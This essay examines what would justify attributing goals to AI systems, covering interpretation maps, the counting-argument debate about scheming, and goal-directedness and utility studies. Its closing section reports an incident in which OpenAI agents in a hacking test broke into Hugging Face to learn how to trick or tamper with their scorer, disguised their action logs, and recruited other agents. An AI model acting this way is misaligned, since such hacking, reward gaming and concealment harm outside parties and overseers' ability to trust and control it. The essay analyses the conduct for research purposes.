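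Two systems that behave identically in every environment can also differ in what happens when someone alters them. Suppose one thermostat has a hidden dial set to 20 and another has a strip that always closes the contact at 20 degrees. They would behave the same way in any room, but an engineer who wants 17 degrees can turn the dial of the first and has to rebuild the second. This matters little for thermostats, but it could matter a great deal for correcting a system's goal without damaging its abilities. Shimi could answer that this is a fact about how to modify the system, not about how goal-directed it is now. The two definitions may suit different purposes.

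### Reading beliefs from internal states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) combine the two approaches by asking when an observer may interpret a system's physical states as beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent's rewards depend on a state of the world it can't see directly. The observer chooses an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state of the system a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. The map must be such that when an input changes the system's internal state, the new probabilities follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The system must also always take an action that is optimal given those probabilities.

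Suppose that cheese stays behind one of two doors. Once a minute, a mouse sniffs, and its nose identifies the correct door 80% of the time. The mouse then stands by a door, which is worth 1 if the cheese is there. If it starts out considering both doors equally likely, it should believe that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8 after one smell from the left, and 0.94 after two. One smell from each side should bring it back to 0.5. If the mouse's internal state counts how many more smells came from the left than from the right, an observer can interpret each count as one of these beliefs. If the mouse also stands by the door with more smells, it meets both conditions.

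A second mouse remembers only the last smell and stands by that door. After two smells from the left, it is in the same internal state as after one, so its belief would have to stay the same despite the new evidence. Bayes' rule allows this only if the mouse was already certain. But then a smell from the other side couldn't change its mind, and the mouse would have no reason to change doors. No interpretation map makes this mouse a solution to the problem, so its internal states rule out describing it as solving the problem.

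They rule out much less if the observer can also choose the problem. We could say that the second mouse believes someone moves the cheese at random before every sniff. In that world, only the last smell matters, so after each sniff the mouse should assign a probability of 0.8 to the door that smell indicates, and it is right to stand there.

The two conditions alone do not exclude trivial interpretations. The simplest one uses a world with a single hidden state and a constant reward. There is nothing to learn, and every action is optimal. For a deterministic system, an observer can also find an interpretation that makes its actions the only optimal ones:

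- The hidden world contains an exact copy of the system, and both receive the same random inputs.
- The system is always certain which state the copy is in. Each input shows exactly how the copy will change, so this certainty satisfies Bayes' rule.
- The reward is 1 for doing what the copy would do, and 0 for anything else.

The claim that a system solves some POMDP is therefore empty, but the claim that it solves a specific one, such as finding cheese that stays put, can be false.

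*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion to the paper by McGregor and colleagues, drops internal states and interprets only outward behaviour. This loses some information. A third mouse might keep a full count of its smells but still stand by the door it smelled last. It would behave exactly like the second mouse, but it would have internal states that fit correct beliefs about cheese that stays put, even though it doesn't act on them.

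## What would justify saying that a present-day AI system has a goal?

A company that lets a language model handle its accounts needs to know what the model will do with new invoices next month. Saying that the model has the goal of balancing the books is useful only if it helps predict this. A goal inferred from last month's log fits that log perfectly but doesn't help predict anything new, and scoring the model against its own text has the same weakness. Whoever attributes the goal should name it before the test and say what result would count against it.

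A language model may pursue the goal in its instructions. It may also have picked up goals in training that nobody gave it. These goals worry safety researchers more because nobody knows in advance what to test for.

### Counting goals that nobody has observed

Some researchers have tried to predict such goals by argument. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. One argument he set out is based on the number of possible goals. A huge range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. If far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, training will probably produce a schemer.

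Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this argument in 2024, partly because the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned five yes-or-no answers that follow a simple pattern, and is then given five more questions. There are 32 ways to answer the new questions and only one continues the pattern, so a plain count gives the network a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Real networks do much better, because training doesn't choose at random among all the answers that fit.

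Evan Hubinger, who had used counting arguments himself, replied that he would count programs rather than sets of answers, giving shorter programs more weight. If the pattern takes 3 bits to describe and a list of ten answers takes 11 bits, the pattern has a weight of 1/8, while the 31 lists that break it have a total weight of about 1/66. The pattern is then about eight times as likely as all of those lists together. This way of counting doesn't predict that networks fail to learn, so the fact that they do learn is no objection to it. Belrose and Pope's side answered that there was no reason to expect results about programs to apply to neural networks.

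Carlsmith had not endorsed the plain count either. He relied on a looser version, in which many possible goals would lead to scheming, so scheming deserves serious weight unless we have reason to think that training avoids those goals. Belrose and Pope thought this still treated the possible results of training as roughly equally likely. They seem right that we can learn little from the number of possible goals until we know which ones training favours. But that also means we can't use the count as a reason to think scheming is unlikely.

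Their other objection was to *goal realism*, their name for the view that a network's goal is something inside it, distinct from its tendencies to behave in certain ways. On their view, saying that a network has a goal just summarises those tendencies. If so, training does not have to put one of countless candidate goals into the network, and there are no candidates to count. They complained that goal realism leads to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives.

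One critic replied that such speculation is unfalsifiable only if nobody ever develops tools that can show what a network is doing inside. Another argued that somebody could presumably change a human brain so that the person consistently pursued different goals, even if the brain has no single place where goals are stored. The same critic conceded that the first extremely useful AI systems might well lack the hidden goals that the usual story about scheming requires. A third asked whether Belrose and Pope really expected models not to learn to plan for outcomes when developers train them directly on tasks that reward it.

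The dispute about goal realism matters less for prediction than it seems to, because both sides need evidence about particular models. Belrose and Pope's view is compatible with the claim that "this model would behave differently if it thought nobody was checking", since that is a claim about tendencies. A realist who defines optimisers by internal search, as Hubinger and colleagues did, can look for the search, but finding it would not show how often training tends to produce each kind of goal.

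Belrose and Pope offered a general reason for optimism. They argued that networks tend to generalise as people want, since networks that didn't would have no commercial use. A critic replied that developers have learned to guess how networks will generalise, and collect more data when a guess turns out wrong. This seems to explain the commercial success better, but it is no reason for optimism about situations in which developers can't see that their guess was wrong.

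### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Goals stated in a model's instructions are easier to test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, compares a model's results with what its abilities would allow, which requires estimating those abilities separately.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of around 10% of the block's height. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Measuring each nine times reduces that to less than 1%.

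In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors, added them to the true heights, and simulated a builder that picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the model's real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, the model wasn't using an ability it had shown in the estimation task, which would count against saying that it was doing its best to build a tall tower.

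They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most of the models fell clearly short on at least some tasks.

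Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain such a shortfall, since, judging by their logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how its parts fitted together. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost track of a long conversation, and found that this didn't account for the drop. Effort seems to be part of the explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers with encouragement in the instructions and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

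Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could then be pursuing a second goal alongside the stated one. The score would correctly show that the stated goal doesn't fully explain what the model does, but it wouldn't identify the second goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal in the instructions.

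The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on most measures of persistence, such as how willing a model was to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is the most useful result for prediction, because it means a model's score on one task is some guide to how it will behave on another. However, all of these tasks involve blocks, and newer models have replaced the eight in the study. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions.

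### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated goals by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B".

They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

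P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and tested them on others.

The fit improved as models became more capable, and their preferences became more transitive. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. Some of the values were alarming,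 such as GPT-4o's fitted utilities, which by their calculation implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Frequent cycles or poor predictions for new pairs would have counted against the claim, so the results show that the choices are far from random. But a system can pass both tests without caring about any outcome. If a program always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function that ranks outcomes alphabetically predicts all of them. The open-ended questions are better evidence because they don't present the same pair of options in the same format, though they still only test what the model would say.

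The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model with a fixed habit of answering "A" will seem indifferent between the two outcomes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of asking, and other work in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their choices revealed.

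Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Moving up the ladder should never make a model less likely to choose the outcome. For example, a model that prefers saving a forest to some other outcome should also prefer saving a larger forest to it.

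On average across 16 versions of various models, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models compared the steps directly, they put them in the intended order 97.3% of the time, so unclear ladders can't explain the falls.

One changed answer out of 20 is enough to make a sequence dip and fail the test, even if it rises everywhere else. But a model that gives the same answer at every step passes, even if it is insensitive to the difference between steps. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's choices hardly changed from step to step, and with reasoning on it had the smallest share of sequences with a statistically clear trend, at 58%. Part of its high score may therefore come from not responding to the ladder at all.

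The models did better on a less strict test. Ajayi and colleagues used a statement's position on its ladder to help predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the resulting formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the steps were shuffled. The models therefore have tendencies that carry over to new cases, but these don't form one consistent ranking. Coherence also didn't always increase with size, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

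Some of the reversals may be mistakes in acting on a stable preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together. It assumes that a model usually follows the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely to be chosen, and sometimes picks at random. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires some such assumption about the form the mistakes take. The paper also checks whether preferences from standard economic choice tasks match those inferred from strategic interactions, as they should if the model has a goal that holds across conditions.

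### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

If a model's ranking of outcomes is a set of goals, the model should put more effort into tasks that bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

They first repeated the earlier procedure with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better,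 without seeing the promised outcome.

| What differed between the two versions | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

(The percentages leave out ties.)

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference, since the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows make this result informative. The appeal to make an effort improved the writing, so the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models didn't ignore what the instructions said about consequences.

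One defence of the fitted utilities is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. A goal can't affect a system's behaviour if the system sees no connection between the two. A less plausible defence is that even the low-ranked outcomes were often good. In three of the four groups they were lives saved, and a doctor who would rather save ten patients than two still tries hard to save two. But this doesn't explain why promising a highly ranked outcome was no better than promising nothing, as Zhou and Ackerman found.

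The study leaves open the possibility that these models have goals, but it shows that a utility function can predict one kind of behaviour very well and another hardly at all. An engineer who learned that a model ranked one country's lives above another's would have good reason to expect biased answers to similar questions, but much less reason to expect the model to do worse work for a charity in the country it ranked lower.

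### Looking at moves and internal maps together

Behavioural tests leave it unclear whether a failure comes from a missing goal or a mistaken belief, so Arghal and colleagues both ran grid tests on GPT-OSS-20B and examined its activations.

Their tests with a key show how changing the conditions can distinguish a means from an end. The model fetched the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, but in only 17% of runs when the key was useless. If keys had been a goal in themselves, the door should have made little difference. A third layout had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model whose only goal was to reach the square should have shown no preference for that route, so this is further evidence that a description of the model should include a weak attraction to keys.

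The internal evidence is less conclusive. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best decoder identified the first move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in only about 7% of cases, though guessing would manage this in just 0.1%. The decoder also predicted all the moves at once, so it couldn't work out later moves from earlier ones. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan.

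The map that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed from the activations accounted for some of the model's mistakes. But averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5% on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, we would expect the reverse. They suggest that the model represents positions only roughly, which a map with one exact position for the goal can't capture. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

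A classifier may be able to read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as the goal implies. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal square was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in one layer, at the points where their classifiers had read the map, had no effect. The map may be a by-product of processing the text, or the model may store the same information in many places. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the map has a causal role in the model's choice of moves.

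### Lessons from talking apes

Reports about what AI systems want often rest on less systematic evidence than these experiments, such as a striking transcript. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They warned those studying AI scheming against the same mistakes.

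The best-known anecdote concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language and reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird. Even a more detailed account of the event wouldn't settle which explanation is right. That would require a record of all her sign combinations, including the ones that made no sense, and an idea of how often a suitable pair would turn up by chance.

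Transcripts from language models are even more tempting to read as evidence of a goal, because the models write in the first person about what they are trying to do. A model that writes "I must win" has learned from many texts in which people who write such things go on to act in certain ways. To find out whether the model will act that way too, we need to look at its behaviour elsewhere. A single transcript in which a model behaves modestly is also an anecdote, and does not show that the model lacks such a goal.

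### Why did the agents break into Hugging Face?

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an investigator can do without an experiment. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, although stealing the answers would have been an obvious motive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

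The two explanations differ on what the agents lacked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag. The agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task long before the attack began, so an answer key would have added little to what they knew. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, and the benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its targets. But the agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the flag improperly, so information about the scorer was valuable to them.

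As far as METR could tell, the belief was false, because OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents' behaviour would have seemed very odd to an observer who knew only the facts about the scorer. If the investigators had been free to attribute any belief to the agents, they could have made the behaviour fit any goal, as McGregor and colleagues' theorem implies. They avoided this problem because the agents had discussed the belief in their messages to each other for days before the attack, so the investigators didn't have to invent it.

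The investigators also had the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to gain access to shared equipment and passwords. "Mainly" is therefore a claim about hundreds of agents with a mixture of reasons rather than a single agent with one plan.

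Written reasoning can mislead if the system has learned to make it look innocent. That seems less likely here, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. They worked hard to disguise the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. When they explained why they wanted to alter the record, they always wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

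Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score shouldn't do this if it could still pass. But other agents deliberately recruited volunteers that had little of their budget left, and told some that they had no chance of passing anyway. An agent that expects to fail gives up nothing by volunteering, so these cases are only weak evidence that the volunteers cared about the group. They don't strongly support the view that the volunteers were purely selfish either, since a selfish agent would have had no reason to help.

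Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes applies less to this investigation than to most. The investigators had about 1,300 complete or nearly complete transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they believe cover the great majority of the agents' relevant activity. They could therefore check how common a reason was instead of quoting the most dramatic example. But nobody could read that much in six days, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

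A simpler explanation for why so many agents joined may be that they do what other agents ask, which wouldn't require a goal concerning the scorer. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, and on the message board they received requests that they may have taken for instructions. This explanation fits the agents that joined projects better than the ones that started them, and the investigators didn't examine the training.

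The explanations predict different results for the next test. If the agents wanted information about the scorer, telling them exactly how it works should remove most of their reason to break in anywhere. If they wanted answers, telling them this should make little difference. If they were doing what other agents asked, preventing communication between them should be enough to stop the attempts. An experimenter could try each change on fresh copies of the model and count how many still tried to break in. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and locked away after the incident.
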